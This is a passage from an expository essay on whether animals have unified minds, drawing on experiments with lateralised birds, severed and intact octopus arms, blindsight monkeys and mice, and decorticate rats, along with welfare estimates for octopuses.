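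A bird whose brain halves develop more differently may therefore become better at combining what they have learned, perhaps because the pathways that share information between the halves also need early light to develop properly. The 2025 experiment found meta-control in both light-exposed and dark-incubated pigeons, so one half's rule can apparently prevail without early light. Combining what the two halves have learned, however, seems to depend on it.

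The comparison has some weaknesses. The normal pigeons came from local breeders and the others from the laboratory's own pairs, so the groups differed in more than light exposure. Each bird also had only six trials with B and D. Light before hatching may also improve thinking more generally. *Prenatal light exposure affects number sense and the mental number line* (2025) tested chicks that had learned to peck a particular item in a row and then saw the row turned to face them. Using only the left eye, light-exposed chicks picked the fourth item from the left more often than chance, while dark-incubated chicks did not.

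Dark-incubated pigeons, however, could solve the ranking problem after training with both eyes open, so a general weakness in reasoning doesn't easily explain their failure. They apparently had trouble when they had learned one half of the ranking through each eye.

It is less certain that the normal birds reasoned from B to C to D. B had appeared alongside A, which was always the correct choice, and D had appeared alongside E, which was always the wrong one. Some of A's value might have transferred to B. Manns and Römling acknowledge that they cannot tell reasoning from association here, but point out that a bird would have to compare the values of B and D in either case.

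That comparison could be crude. The half that had learned about B might produce a strong urge to peck it, and the other half a weaker urge to peck D. The bird would then follow the stronger urge without either half knowing the other's colours. This thin kind of access unity could also explain Abel the monkey's hesitation. But the same process should have worked in the dark-incubated birds, whose separate halves learned equally well. Their failure suggests that the brain halves of normal birds exchange more than the strength of an urge, unless incubation in the dark also changes how strong those urges are.

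### Searching for grain while watching for a predator

Two brain halves can also be useful because they do different things. A feeding chick has to find grain among pebbles while watching for hawks. Chicks exposed to light before hatching tend to use the right eye and left hemisphere to find food, and the left eye and right hemisphere to respond to predators.

In 2004, Lesley Rogers, Paolo Zucca and Giorgio Vallortigara tested how well light-exposed and dark-incubated chicks could find grain scattered among pebbles while watching for a model predator. The light-exposed chicks did better at both tasks. *Hemispheric specialization and dual processing in strongly versus weakly lateralized chicks* (2005) reports that the predator made the dark-incubated chicks worse at finding grain.

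Lateralised chicks may do better because they can search with one half of the brain and keep watch with the other, while the two tasks interfere with each other in less lateralised chicks. The 2005 follow-up, which tested chicks with one or both eyes open, suggests another possible cause. Dark-incubated chicks learned the grain task poorly even with one eye covered, and so did light-exposed chicks that could use only the left eye. Perhaps dark-incubated chicks lack a hemisphere that is especially good at telling grain from pebbles, and would struggle for reasons other than doing two things at once.

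A similar experiment with fish supports the first explanation. *Brain and Behavioral Asymmetry* describes lateralised topminnows that watched a predator with one eye and used the other to catch prey. Less lateralised topminnows kept switching eyes between the two tasks and were slower to catch prey. Here the researchers could observe both how the fish divided the tasks between their eyes and how well they performed.

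This division of labour leaves an animal somewhat more vulnerable on one side. In an experiment described in *Brain Lateralization and Cognitive Capacity*, a predator's silhouette approached chicks from one side while they pecked at grain and mealworms. Light-exposed chicks noticed it sooner on the left than on the right, while dark-incubated chicks noticed it equally quickly on both sides. *Survival with an asymmetrical brain* (Vallortigara, 2005) reports that toads and dunnarts (small marsupials) also react more to predators on the left.

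The chick's response to a predator approaching from the left also shows how the halves work together. The researchers timed how long the chick took to stop pecking and give a startled call. The sight of the predator went mainly to the right hemisphere, but it stopped a search for food guided mainly by the left. A simple alarm in the lower brain might be enough to do this, so the result doesn't show that both halves recognised the predator.

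A bird's attention is limited even though its brain has two halves. *Dimensions of corvid consciousness* describes experiments in which blue jays, relatives of crows, became worse at noticing targets at the edge of their view when the food they were looking for was hard to see. If each half of the brain had its own supply of attention, a harder search in one half would not have to make the other less watchful. These results are only suggestive, though, because one half may have been handling both the search and some of the targets.

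### Two brains competing for one body

Two-headed snakes are a much clearer case of two decision-makers in one body. Each head has its own brain, eyes and mouth. The animal behaviour researcher Gordon Burghardt described heads that fought over which would swallow their prey, although the food would nourish the same body either way. The heads can also try to go in different directions.

Nothing like this happens when a pigeon sees a difficult pair of colours. It may take longer than usual to peck, or not peck at all. This is weak evidence against two subjects struggling for control of the pigeon. The snake's heads can fight openly because each has a mouth, but two subjects that shared a beak would have fewer ways to show a disagreement. If they had lived together since before hatching, they might also rarely disagree.

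Two-headed snakes are also rare and malformed, so one animal may not show what usually happens when two brains share a body. One head may be weaker or less developed, and if the other usually gets its way, that may only be because it controls the muscles better. People are also more likely to report fights between the heads than periods without conflict. Even a careful record of one snake's conflicts would not show how much information passes between its brains. To find out, researchers would have to train one head on a task and test the other.

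### Whether divided work means a divided mind

A chick that searches with one eye and keeps watch with the other has a mind with specialised parts, as the integrated-mind hypothesis predicts. Human brains also divide their work, with speech mostly on the left, and few people conclude that someone who talks while looking for their keys has two minds. Specialisation is a sign of disunity only when information stays in one part even though the animal needs it in another.

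By that standard, the dark-incubated pigeons provide the best evidence of disunity in these experiments. Each half of the brain had learned its part of the ranking, but the birds couldn't reliably combine the parts. Yet they solved the same kind of problem after learning it with both eyes open. As with the rabbits, a failure that depends on covering an eye during training is weak evidence for two subjects. More plausibly, one bird can combine some of what it knows but not the rest, depending on how it learned it and how its brain developed.

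## Octopus arms, headless animals and other semi-independent parts

A much older test than covering an eye or cutting a commissure is to cut up the animal's body and see what each piece can still do. In *On the Soul*, Aristotle noted that some insects live for a while after being cut in two, and that each half still senses and moves. He reasoned that anything that senses also feels pleasure and pain, and therefore has desires. He thought that an uncut insect had one soul in fact and several potentially.

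Later writers have disputed both steps of this argument. A severed part might sense things without feeling anything. Even if it does feel something, the feeling may have begun only when the part was severed.

### Animals without heads

In 1853 the physiologist Eduard Pflüger put acid on the skin of a headless frog, and the frog wiped it off with the foot on the same side. Pflüger then cut off that foot. After some useless movements of the stump, the frog used its other foot. Pflüger concluded that the spinal cord is conscious, because the frog had changed its method when the usual one failed.

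The philosopher Hermann Lotze accepted the observation but not the conclusion. He proposed that the frog's intelligent behaviour while it still had a brain had left traces in the spinal cord, which could now produce the same movements without feeling. This explains practised movements better than new ones, and few frogs have had much practice at wiping with the opposite foot. But the frog may have found the new movement without looking for one. If the burning skin kept exciting the spinal cord, the excitation could have spread to more and more muscles until some movement happened to remove the acid.

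In 1869 Friedrich Goltz slowly heated frogs in water. A frog with a brain struggled to get out, while a frog without one sat still until it died. Goltz took this to mean that the brainless frog felt nothing. But it may only have lacked the nerve circuits for escaping, so his experiment is no more decisive than Pflüger's.

A headless animal can also learn. In 1962 the zoologist Adrian Horridge hung up headless cockroaches in pairs. Whenever the first cockroach let its leg drop into a dish of salt water, both cockroaches got an electric shock to the leg, wherever the second one's leg was. Horridge then tested the two separately, shocking each one only when it lowered its own leg. The cockroaches that had been able to avoid shocks by raising the leg now received fewer than their partners. Both had received the same number of shocks in the first stage, so the shocks alone do not explain the difference.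 The timing might explain some of it, because a shock could affect a lowered leg differently from a raised one.

Later researchers found similar learning in a single isolated cluster of cockroach nerve cells, and in the lower spinal cords of rats after cutting them off from the brain. People with a completely severed spinal cord still pull a leg away from something harmful, although they say they feel nothing there. Their reports come from the brain, so if the lower cord had experiences of its own, the patients would not know about them, just as the speaking hemisphere of a split-brain patient cannot report what the other one has seen. Most of us conclude that a spinal cord can do such things without experience, but these reports cannot confirm it.

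These preparations show that a part can sense, aim a movement, keep trying and learn a simple rule without help from the brain. Telling whether it also feels anything is as hard as it was in 1853. The question is more pressing for octopuses, because their arms have far more neurons than a cockroach has.

### Eight arms and a small brain

An octopus has about 500 million neurons, roughly as many as a dog. *Where Is It Like to Be an Octopus?* (Carls-Diamante, 2022) gives 45 to 50 million for the central brain, 120 to 180 million for the two optic lobes, which process signals from the eyes, and 350 million for the eight arms. The average arm therefore has about 44 million neurons, almost as many as the central brain. Yet only about 30,000 nerve fibres connect the brain, the optic lobes and the arms. Sperry thought a few hundred thousand fibres might be enough to reunite the halves of a split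 brain.

An *axial nerve cord* runs down the middle of each arm. Each sucker has its own small cluster of neurons. Neighbouring clusters have no direct link, so signals between suckers go through the axial cord. At the base of the arms, a ring of fibres called the *interbrachial commissure* joins the arms to each other and to the brain.

Researchers describe this arrangement in two ways. The biologist Frank Grasso wrote of an octopus with "two brains", one in the head and one made up of the connected arm cords. Other accounts, including the reviews *Cephalopod Brains* (2018) and *Multiple Longitudinal Tracts in the Cephalopod Arm Sensorimotor System* (2026), compare the axial cord to a vertebrate's spinal cord. On the second description, a severed arm is closely comparable to Pflüger's frog.

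An arm also has parts of its own. *Neuronal segmentation in cephalopod arms* (Olson, Schulz and Ragsdale, 2024) reports that the neurons of the axial cord lie in repeated segments along the arm. Nerves leaving the cord at neighbouring points follow different routes, so several segments must work together to control the muscles around them. These smaller parts are a problem for the argument that an arm has a mind because it can work independently. A sucker can also grip by itself, so the same reasoning might lead to hundreds of minds in each arm.

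The octopus's brain has little detailed control over its arms. In mammals, parts of the brain map the body, with neighbouring patches representing neighbouring body parts. Levy and Hochner (2017), in *Embodied Organization of Octopus vulgaris Morphology, Vision, and Locomotion*, explain that such maps help animals with skeletons match what they sense to how they move. An octopus's arm has no joints and can bend or twist anywhere, so a map of its possible positions would have to be enormous. When Letizia Zullo and colleagues electrically stimulated the octopus brain's highest movement centres, several arms moved in the same way, and they could not get a particular arm to move alone. The brain seems to choose an action, such as reaching, and leave most of the details to the arms.

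### What a severed arm can do

In 1963 C. H. F. Rowell reported that, for up to three hours, the suckers of a severed octopus arm still gripped whatever touched them. If he pricked the arm with a pin, the skin flinched and the arm moved away. It also bent and pushed out its suckers in a way that would probably make them touch the pin.

The severed arm gripped harder than Rowell could normally get an intact octopus to grip. The brain therefore probably holds the suckers back much of the time, and cutting off the arm removes this restraint. If so, severed arms make attached arms seem more independent than they are.

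German Sumbre and colleagues (2001) studied how an octopus reaches, which it usually does by sending a bend along the arm from base to tip. They cut the connection between an arm and the brain, then stimulated the arm with electricity or touch. The arm extended in almost the same way as in an intact animal. The arm's own nerves must therefore contain the instructions for reaching, while the brain normally decides when to reach and in roughly which direction.

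The arms can even avoid getting in each other's way with little help from the brain, because a chemical in an octopus's skin stops its suckers from gripping its own arms. This partly explains why the arms don't tangle, so the absence of tangles is weaker evidence than it might seem that a single mind is keeping track of all eight.

### How the brain uses an arm

For decades, octopuses failed tasks that required them to connect a reward with the position of an arm. In *Octopus vulgaris uses visual information to determine the location of its arm* (2011), Gutnick, Byrne and colleagues had octopuses put a single arm into a maze with three possible destinations. The octopuses learned to steer the arm to the food by sight. The eyes send their signals to the optic lobes, so visual information must have reached the arm from there.

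The blog NeuroDojo (2011) noted that the researchers did not yet have strong evidence that the octopuses combined sight with touch. An octopus could aim its arm by sight and then move it without using any feedback. The blog suggested moving the food after the arm started moving, to see whether the octopus corrected its reach.

Gutnick and other colleagues tested the signals coming back in a different way. *Do octopuses' arms have a mind of their own?*, an account from OIST, the Okinawan institute where she had worked, describes two versions of a Y-shaped maze with opaque walls, so the octopus could see neither the food nor its arm inside. In the first version, each of six octopuses had to learn whether to send an arm left or right, and a net blocked the food on the wrong side. Five learned the correct direction, usually pushing the arm quickly and straight through the tube.

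In the second version, one tube was rough and the other smooth, and another six octopuses had to learn which texture led to food. The textures changed sides, so a fixed movement wouldn't work. Again, five of the six learned. Their arms now moved slowly, feeling one tube before continuing along it or switching to the other.

Once an octopus had learned either task, it could also do it with arms it had not used before. So the arms were not learning separately, unlike the two halves of a split-brain cat's brain. OIST concludes that the learning took place in the brain. That is likely, but the transfer alone does not rule out a more direct route between the arms, since the interbrachial commissure also connects them. Either way, information from one arm was available to the others. *Use of Peripheral Sensory Information for Central Nervous Control of Arm Movement* (2020), which reported the experiments,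 concludes that the arms can do a great deal independently but are also under central control.

However, some information seems to stay in the arms. *Lessons for Robotics From the Control Architecture of the Octopus*, a 2022 review, describes older experiments by Martin Wells in which octopuses failed to learn to tell objects apart by weight. An arm has to pull harder on a heavier object, so its nerves probably respond to weight, but the octopus apparently can't use that information to choose between objects. Cutting grooves into simple shapes also made it harder for octopuses to distinguish them by touch, perhaps because the brain receives signals about how much a surface distorts the suckers but not about exactly where the suckers are.

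This is a failure of access unity, but a fairly modest one. Much of what people's spinal cords do to keep them upright is also unavailable to them when they make decisions, and we don't usually infer that the cord has a mind.

Carls-Diamante reports that octopuses can do a task with one eye after learning it with the other, though not quite as well. Learning transfers better between an octopus's eyes than between a rabbit's. The transfer weakens as surgeons remove more of the *vertical lobes*, a part of the brain involved in memory.

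### The rubber arm

In the *rubber hand illusion*, an experimenter strokes a person's hidden real hand and a visible fake hand at the same time. Most people begin to feel that the fake hand is their own. In *Rubber arm illusion in octopus*, Kawashima and Ikeda (2025) tried something similar with plain-body octopuses. They tested six animals, according to Green Prophet's *Octopus falls for the rubber arm trick* (2025).

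Researchers made a fake arm from soft gel and placed it above one of an octopus's real arms. They touched both arms in matching places at the same time, then pinched the fake one with tweezers. According to Cadete and Longo's summary in *Body ownership* (2025), the octopus pulled back its real arm in 79% of trials, changed its posture in other ways in 56%, changed colour in 47% and fled in 25%.

Three control conditions help to explain why. In one, the experimenters touched the two arms at different times, in another they touched neither arm, and in the third the real arm was curved while the fake one was straight. The octopus pulled back its arm in no more than 10% of trials in any of these conditions, and it almost never showed the other responses.

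A simpler explanation than a sense of ownership is that the octopus learned to expect a touch on its arm whenever it saw one on the fake arm, so seeing a pinch made it expect one. The result with the curved arm counts against this, because the shape of the real arm should not have mattered so much if simple association were enough. The octopus must have compared what it saw with how its own arm was lying, which requires the brain to have more information about posture than the older experiments on touch would suggest. Perhaps the brain receives an arm's overall shape but not the position of every sucker.

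The experiment is good evidence of access unity, because the octopus combined sight, touch and posture, and its arm, skin and whole body then responded together. An arm without input from the eyes could not have reacted to tweezers that never touched it. But six animals is a small sample, and repeated trials with the same animal provide less evidence than the same number of trials with different animals.

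It is harder to say whether the octopus felt that the arm was its own. Cadete and Longo point out that an octopus may have a sophisticated system for defending its body without experiencing that body as its own. They still think that the need to combine several senses and the range of responses favour conscious awareness. These features rule out a simple reflex, but a complicated defence could also be unconscious, so the result is better evidence of how the octopus uses information than of what it experiences.

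### Where an octopus's experience might be

The philosopher Sidney Carls-Diamante has made the most sustained case for minds in the arms. In *The octopus and the unity of consciousness* (2017), she argued that an octopus's consciousness may well not be unified, because the parts of its nervous system work independently and communicate little. *Cephalopod Behavior*, a 2022 review, traces this conclusion to her assumption that the structure of an animal's consciousness follows the structure of its nervous system (the *isomorphism thesis*).

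In 2019 she argued that each arm is a separate *cognitive system*, meaning one that can use its own senses to coordinate its own movements. A severed octopus arm still senses and moves, whereas the visual part of a person's brain would no longer process anything useful if it were removed. She infers that the arm is a system in its own right and that the visual part of the brain belongs to a larger one.

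In *Counting subjects*, Gottlieb and Fischer (2024) object that this argument infers what an intact octopus is like from what happens when someone cuts it up. Puccetti's argument about ordinary human brains has the same weakness. Carls-Diamante herself allows that the brain may absorb the arms' separate systems while the animal is whole. Gottlieb and Fischer add that even if the arms have minds, those minds could be entirely unconscious.

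In her 2022 paper, she is more cautious about how many experiences an octopus has, and considers where in its body they arise. She suggests that each arm might support a simple awareness of the world, which normally merges into the whole animal's experience. A separate experience would then appear only after the arm was cut off, much as a division in a split-brain patient appears mainly in the laboratory.

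She draws partly on Ezequiel Morsella's theory that consciousness helps an animal settle conflicts over how to move, since a body can usually do only one thing at a time. She thinks an arm might need consciousness for the same reason, because its many muscles have to work together. But the theory seems to fit the whole octopus at least as well. If one arm pulls towards a crab and another towards a den, the conflict is between the arms, and eight separate streams of consciousness would not settle it.

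Godfrey-Smith thinks the number of subjects in an octopus may depend on what it is doing. As Gottlieb and Fischer describe his view, there may be one subject while the brain controls the arms and two when it doesn't, one based in the brain and the other in the network of arms. The number could change quickly, and the two subjects might share some feelings, which would be a case of partial unity. He presents this as a possibility, but on balance thinks an octopus is unlikely to contain several subjects.

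The texture maze is a problem for the two-subject part of this proposal. One would expect an arm feeling its way along a dark tube to act largely on its own, yet the octopus could use what it had learned with one arm when it explored with another. Perhaps the brain stayed in control because food was at stake, and gives up control only during idle exploration. To support the proposal, researchers would need to find times when an octopus's arms stop using what the animal has learned.

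In *Gradualism and the Evolution of Experience*, Godfrey-Smith (2021) argues that experience probably evolved by degrees, so that some animals had it only partly. If body parts can also have it only partly, an arm could be a borderline case, and there might be no whole number of subjects in an octopus. Gottlieb and Fischer assume that there is always a definite number.

Jennifer Mather, a psychologist who studies octopuses, is closer to the ordinary view that an octopus has one mind. A 2021 paper in her series *The Case for Octopus Consciousness* considers three challenges to unity: the division of work between the two sides of the brain, the independence of the arms, and competition between the senses. The last paper in the series (Mather 2022) lists "neural unity" among the features octopuses may have. The maze and rubber-arm results support her view if unity means that information from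 different parts can guide the whole animal. They give less support to the further claim that an octopus has all its experiences together.

### From minds to welfare

The number of subjects in an octopus might matter morally, because nine animals in pain are worse than one. Joe Gottlieb, in *Octopuses (Probably) Don't Have Nine Minds*, considers whether people who want to reduce suffering should count an octopus more than once. He wrote it for Rethink Priorities, a research organisation that compares the welfare of different species. He divides the problem into four questions, each of which arises only if the answer to the one before it is yes:

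1. Does an octopus normally contain more than one mind, for example one for the brain and one for each arm?
2. Are these minds conscious?
3. Can they have experiences that feel good or bad?
4. When something harms one of them, does it also affect the others?

Gottlieb finds some evidence for several minds, mainly in Carls-Diamante's work, but thinks this evidence depends on a very generous definition of a mind. He finds no evidence that the arms are conscious or that anything feels good or bad to them, so he does not go on to the fourth question.

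The argument for two subjects in split-brain patients can start from people who remain conscious after losing a whole hemisphere. It doesn't apply to octopus arms, because nobody knows of a conscious creature that resembles a single arm.

Another approach is to ask what theories of consciousness imply about an arm. On global workspace theory, information becomes conscious when the brain makes it available to many processes at once, such as memory and planning. An octopus may have such a workspace, but an arm would need its own to be conscious by itself. On the higher-order-thought theory, the arm would have to be aware of its own states. There is no evidence that an arm meets either condition.

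Tononi's integrated information theory allows consciousness in simpler systems, but when one system lies inside another, only the one that integrates more information is conscious. An arm might therefore have no consciousness of its own while attached, and gain it only when cut off. But only a thin bundle of fibres joins the arms to the rest of the animal, so each arm might integrate more information than the whole octopus does. Nobody has done the calculation, so the theory does not yet favour either answer.

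Gottlieb also looks for kinds of learning that might indicate consciousness, such as *trace conditioning*, in which an animal learns to connect two events with a gap between them, and quickly learning to reverse a rule. Octopuses seem able to reverse rules quickly, but there is no evidence that a single arm can learn in either way. This would be stronger evidence against consciousness in an arm if someone had tried to teach isolated arms and failed. Rowell's severed arms stayed responsive for up to three hours, which might be long enough to train one with something like Horridge's method.

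The evidence suggests that an octopus's pain depends on its brain. Robyn Crook (2021) injected acid into the arms of pygmy octopuses, which then groomed the injured spot. They stopped when she numbed it. They also preferred a chamber where they had received pain relief to one where they had received the injection. Gottlieb suggests that the octopus may have felt pain *in* the arm without the arm itself feeling any. He reports Crook's view that the brain processes harmful signals and the arms don't. But the arms must do some of this processing, because the severed arms that Rowell tested pulled away from a pin. Remembering where something hurt and choosing a different place requires more than pulling away, and only whole animals have shown they can do it.

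Gottlieb cites patients in a vegetative state, who may grimace or withdraw, as evidence that pulling away doesn't require conscious pain. One reader objected that some of these patients may be conscious, since brain scans suggest they can follow instructions. Another commenter on Gottlieb's summary suggested headless frogs instead, but Pflüger and Lotze disagreed about whether a headless frog feels anything. People with severed spinal cords are a better example, although they can report only what reaches their brains.

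### Whether to assume one subject

Gottlieb's conclusion depends on assuming that an animal has one subject unless there is strong enough evidence of more. This assumption is a sensible way to avoid inventing a subject for every part that can react to something, and it is easy to overturn in a clear case such as a two-headed snake.

The default assumption that an animal has one subject has less support for octopuses than for dogs, at least before we consider how they behave. We make this assumption about most animals largely because we think it is true of us, and a dog's nervous system is organised much like ours, while an octopus's is not. Experiments since 2011 therefore support Gottlieb's conclusion better than his default does. They show that an octopus's arms share what they learn and respond to what its eyes see, as one would expect if there were a single subject.

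One commenter offered an evolutionary reason for the default. An animal has to move as a whole to feed or escape, so evolution should favour a single consciousness that makes the decisions over several that might conflict. Gottlieb replied that consciousness might be a by-product with little use of its own. Evolution can also prevent conflict without a single consciousness. The chemical that stops an octopus from gripping itself prevents conflict between its arms whether the animal has one subject or nine.

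A default also tells us only what to believe for now. For moral decisions, Gottlieb estimates how likely he is to be wrong. He gives a probability of 0.025, or one in forty, to the hypothesis that an octopus normally contains up to nine subjects capable of welfare. If the alternative is a single subject, the expected number is at most

0.975 × 1 + 0.025 × 9 = 1.2.

This does not mean that an octopus contains one and a fifth subjects. It means that someone who wants to reduce expected suffering should give a harm to an octopus up to 20% more weight than if there were certainly only one subject. Even that requires all nine to suffer equally. If an arm could suffer only a tenth as much as the central subject, the figure would be

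1 + 0.025 × 8 × 0.1 = 1.02.

The kind of harm also matters. Keeping an octopus in bad water might harm all nine subjects, whereas a bite on one arm might harm only two. Gottlieb assumes that only conscious pleasure and pain matter, but people who think an unconscious mind can have interests might give the arms some weight even if nothing feels bad to the arms.

Gottlieb's probability is a considered guess. Bob Fischer, who advised on the work, asked him to imagine thinking through the same evidence many times and to estimate how often he would reach a different conclusion. This is a reasonable way to put a number on a hunch, but it mainly measures how settled his opinion is, and someone who made the same mistake every time would come out very confident. If the probability were one half, the expected number of subjects would be as high as five, so anyone who finds the evidence from the arms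 more persuasive than Gottlieb does could reach a very different answer. At his own figure, the adjustment is small compared with our uncertainty about how much an octopus can suffer.

Gottlieb gives a slightly higher probability, 0.035, to the hypothesis that an octopus contains or splits into up to nine subjects in unusual circumstances, such as after losing all its arms. He calls this hypothesis "non-action-relevant" because people rarely cut off an octopus's arms before it dies. But some restaurants serve octopus arms that are still moving, so whether a severed arm has experiences matters to anyone deciding whether to order them.

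## Dissociations caused by brain damage and drugs

A severed octopus arm shows what a part can do without the rest of the animal. Researchers also damage or drug part of an animal's brain to see what the animal can still do without it. Often one ability disappears while another that normally goes with it remains. These *dissociations* provide much of the evidence that animals' minds have distinct parts.

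### Single and double dissociations

A mouse on a hot plate flicks its paws by reflex. It also licks them, which takes longer and protects the sore skin. In *Deep posteromedial cortical rhythm in dissociation*, Vesuna, Kauvar and colleagues (2020) measured how several drugs affected the two responses. Phencyclidine (PCP), which can make people feel detached from themselves, greatly reduced licking but not flicking.

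This is a *single dissociation*, because one response failed and the other didn't. By itself it is weak evidence that different processes produce the two responses. Licking might simply be easier to disrupt, so that anything that disturbs the mouse stops the licking first. A *double dissociation* rules this out, because it includes a second treatment with the opposite effect. In the same experiments, lidocaine, which numbs the skin, had that effect:

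| Drug | Paw-flicking | Paw-licking |
|---|---|---|
| PCP | Increased | Fell sharply |
| Lidocaine | Fell | No significant change |

Lidocaine reduced flicking but not licking, so licking isn't just the more fragile response, and the two must depend on partly different processes. But lidocaine acts on the skin, so the result doesn't identify a part of the brain that only flicking needs. Perhaps a weak signal from the paw is enough to make a mouse lick but not flick.

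Double dissociations count against the hypothesis that the mind is undifferentiated, which predicts that abilities improve and decline together. They are much weaker evidence about the number of subjects. Blindness and deafness can each occur without the other, yet nobody concludes that a person who can see and hear is two people. Evidence for separate subjects would have to show that each process perceives, learns and chooses for itself, as each half of a split-brain cat's brain arguably does.

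### Monkeys that find targets they report as absent

People who lose the primary visual cortex on one side of the brain usually say they see nothing on the opposite side. But if someone persuades them to guess, many can point to an object there, an ability called *blindsight*.

In the 1960s the psychologist Larry Weiskrantz removed the primary visual cortex of a monkey named Helen, who seemed completely blind a year later. His student Nicholas Humphrey knew that frogs see with the optic tectum, a midbrain structure that Helen still had. *Phenomenal consciousness* (2025) recounts that he sat and played with her, and within hours she was reaching for pieces of apple in his hand. Seven years later she could run around an arena full of obstacles and pick up peanuts. Helen could not indicate whether she experienced any of this as seeing.

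In one task, Alan Cowey and Petra Stoerig's three macaques, which Rosenthal used as evidence of conscious vision, could touch a separate spot to report that no light had appeared. They touched it even when a light had appeared on their blind side. In another task, they didn't have this option and had to touch whichever corner of the screen had flashed. They were right more than 90% of the time, even on the blind side, according to Allen-Hermanson (2010), in *Blindsight in Monkeys, Lost and (perhaps) Found*.

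Cowey and Stoerig (1997), in *Visual detection in monkeys with blindsight*, measured how much vision the monkeys had lost. The monkeys could locate a light on the blind side only if it was roughly two to thirty times brighter than one they could locate on the good side. They located bright lights on the blind side almost perfectly, but in a task that included blank trials, all three responded to such lights as if no light had appeared. In another test, the monkeys had to show whether they saw one light or two. When one of a pair was on the blind side, two of the monkeys consistently responded as if only the other light had appeared.

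The philosophers Christopher Mole and Sean Kelly objected that the monkeys may have seen the flashes consciously in the locating task and overlooked them in the reporting task. The monkeys had a longer rule to remember in the reporting task, which might have left less attention for a weak flash. Allen-Hermanson replies that damage to the visual cortex is unlikely to impair working memory. He accepts, though, that the experiment was flawed because the monkeys did the two tasks in different conditions. He also finds it odd that the monkeys didn't touch the flash in the reporting task, since doing so still earned a reward and they had shown that they could find it.

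A simpler objection, also raised against Rosenthal's argument, is that the weakened signal only fell below the monkeys' threshold for reporting a light. Choosing between places requires no threshold, because a monkey can pick the place with the strongest signal, however weak. A monkey with dim but conscious vision could therefore locate lights that it would report as absent.

Yoshida and Isa (2015), in *Signal detection analysis of blindsight in monkeys*, tested this with two macaques that had lost the left primary visual cortex. Each monkey did two tasks in the same session. In the forced-choice task, a target always appeared in one of two places, and the monkey had to look at it. In the detection task, the same target appeared on only some trials, and the monkey had to look at the target if it appeared and keep its eyes still if it didn't.

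The forced-choice scores allow a prediction for the detection task. Suppose that a monkey identifies the target on a proportion *p* of trials and guesses between the two places on the rest. Its forced-choice score is then

*p* + (1 − *p*)/2,

so *p* is twice the score minus one. A monkey that scores 93.8% must have identified the target on 87.6% of trials, and should look at it about that often in the detection task.

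| Monkey and target | Forced-choice score | Predicted detection | Actual detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| T, blind side | 93.8% | 87.6% | 50.6% |
| A, blind side | 92.4% | 84.8% | 58.3% |
| T, faint target on good side | 83.3% | 66.6% | 70.0% |
| A, faint target on good side | 91.2% | 82.4% | 83.9% |

The monkeys detected far fewer targets on the blind side than predicted. They showed no such shortfall with faint targets on the good side, so a weak signal is not enough to explain it. The longer rule is not enough to explain it either, because it applied on both sides.

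Yoshida and Isa also varied how often a target appeared, which changed how willing the monkeys were to respond. This let them separate that willingness from how well the monkeys could tell a target from a blank. On the blind side, the monkeys were still less sensitive to the target in the detection task than in the forced-choice task. They were also somewhat too ready to move their eyes when the target might be on that side, though this was statistically clear in only one monkey. If the threshold objection were right, they would have been too reluctant.

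This answers the threshold objection well, although only for two monkeys. The monkeys may still have experienced something on the blind side, since they detected about half of the targets there, and keeping their eyes still to earn juice is only roughly equivalent to a person saying "I see nothing". Birch and colleagues suggest that if damage to a brain region causes blindsight, a healthy animal of that species probably uses that region to see consciously. That is reasonable for monkeys, whose visual systems closely resemble ours.

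Blindsight is a failure of access unity, but not obviously of phenomenal unity. If the monkey doesn't experience the target at all, there is no experience of the target that could be separate from the monkey's other experiences.

### Blindsight in mice

In *Acute requirement for the hippocampus in putatively conscious vision*, Bhatla, Cheong and colleagues (2026) found a similar pattern in mice running through a virtual environment. The mice earned a reward for running to a target on the left or right if there was one, and otherwise to a target in the centre. After the researchers removed the left primary visual cortex, the mice mostly ran to the centre even when there was also a target on the right. When the right-hand target appeared alone, they ran to the right more often than when there was no target at all. Fourteen of the 16 mice acted as if they were blind on the right, and eight of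 those 14 showed the blindsight pattern, a proportion similar to that in people.

The researchers also tested whether the target on the right had only become less noticeable, so that it lost out to the one in the centre but still attracted the mouse when it was alone. They dimmed the right-hand target for intact mice until they too ran to the centre. These mice couldn't distinguish a dim target by itself from no target, but after losing the visual cortex they could distinguish a target of normal brightness from no target. Dimming is only one way to make a target less noticeable, but the result matches Yoshida and Isa's control with faint targets.

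The mouse experiments also revealed a general problem with studying brain damage. Temporarily silencing the hippocampus, an area important for memory, caused blindsight-like behaviour. Permanently destroying it had only a minor effect on vision, as did destroying the primary visual cortex with a method that spared the connected part of the thalamus. Destroying both areas caused blindsight-like behaviour again. Given time, each area can apparently compensate for the loss of the other. An ability that survives an old injury may therefore have depended on the damaged area before the injury.

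### Rats without a cerebral cortex

Some rats have lived without nearly all of the cerebral cortex, the outer layer of the brain. Ian Whishaw reviewed the experiments on these *decorticate* rats in 1990. Shiller (2022) summarises their abilities and impairments in *What might decorticate rats tell us about the distribution of consciousness?* They find their way using landmarks, solve basic reasoning tasks and learn to avoid things that hurt them. But they have poor control of the tongue and jaws, groom in unusual postures, are worse mothers and don't hoard food. They also struggle with complex tasks and can't reason abstractly about locations.

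In one experiment, decorticate rats quickly learned to avoid a source of electric shocks, but they didn't bury it in sawdust as normal rats often do. This looks like a dissociation between two defences against the same danger, but Whishaw suggested that the rats may just have had trouble with the movements needed for burying.

These rats still act as single animals. To walk to a place using landmarks, a rat has to combine what it sees with where it is going, and coordinate all four legs to get there. The structures below the cortex must be able to provide that much unity of action and access by themselves. This may also help explain why split-brain cats and monkeys move so normally, since the surgery leaves most of the lower connections intact.

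These lower structures might take control of a rat's behavior only after its cortex has gone, just as the visual cortex and hippocampus seem to compensate for each other in mice. The rats' deficits also suggest that the cortex contributes more than extra detail. For example, rats without a cortex can still find food, but they apparently don't hoard it, which requires carrying it away instead of eating it.

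Losing part of the cortex can also seem worse than losing all of it. The philosopher Adam Shriver asked Shiller how rats without a cortex could avoid painful things when damage to particular cortical areas impairs responses to pain. Shiller's answer draws on the neuroscientist Bjorn Merker's discussion of the *Sprague effect*, in which an animal that has lost the visual cortex on one side recovers some of its vision after further damage to the superior colliculus (the mammalian optic tectum) on the other side. The first injury had apparently upset a balance between the remaining parts, and the second partly restored it. A damaged cortex might similarly interfere with a midbrain that could otherwise respond correctly to pain, and removing the whole cortex would end that interference.

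Nobody has shown that this happens with pain. But the Sprague effect weakens the usual inference from brain damage, because an injury can remove an ability without destroying the part of the brain that produces it. It also suggests that parts of a healthy brain restrain one another, as an octopus's brain seems to restrain the suckers on its arms.

Shiller considers four possible conclusions about consciousness. The midbrain might produce it in people and other mammals, as Merker thinks. Or the midbrain might produce it in rats and the cortex in people. Rats might not be conscious at all. People might also have experiences from both the cortex and the midbrain, but be unable to report those from the midbrain.

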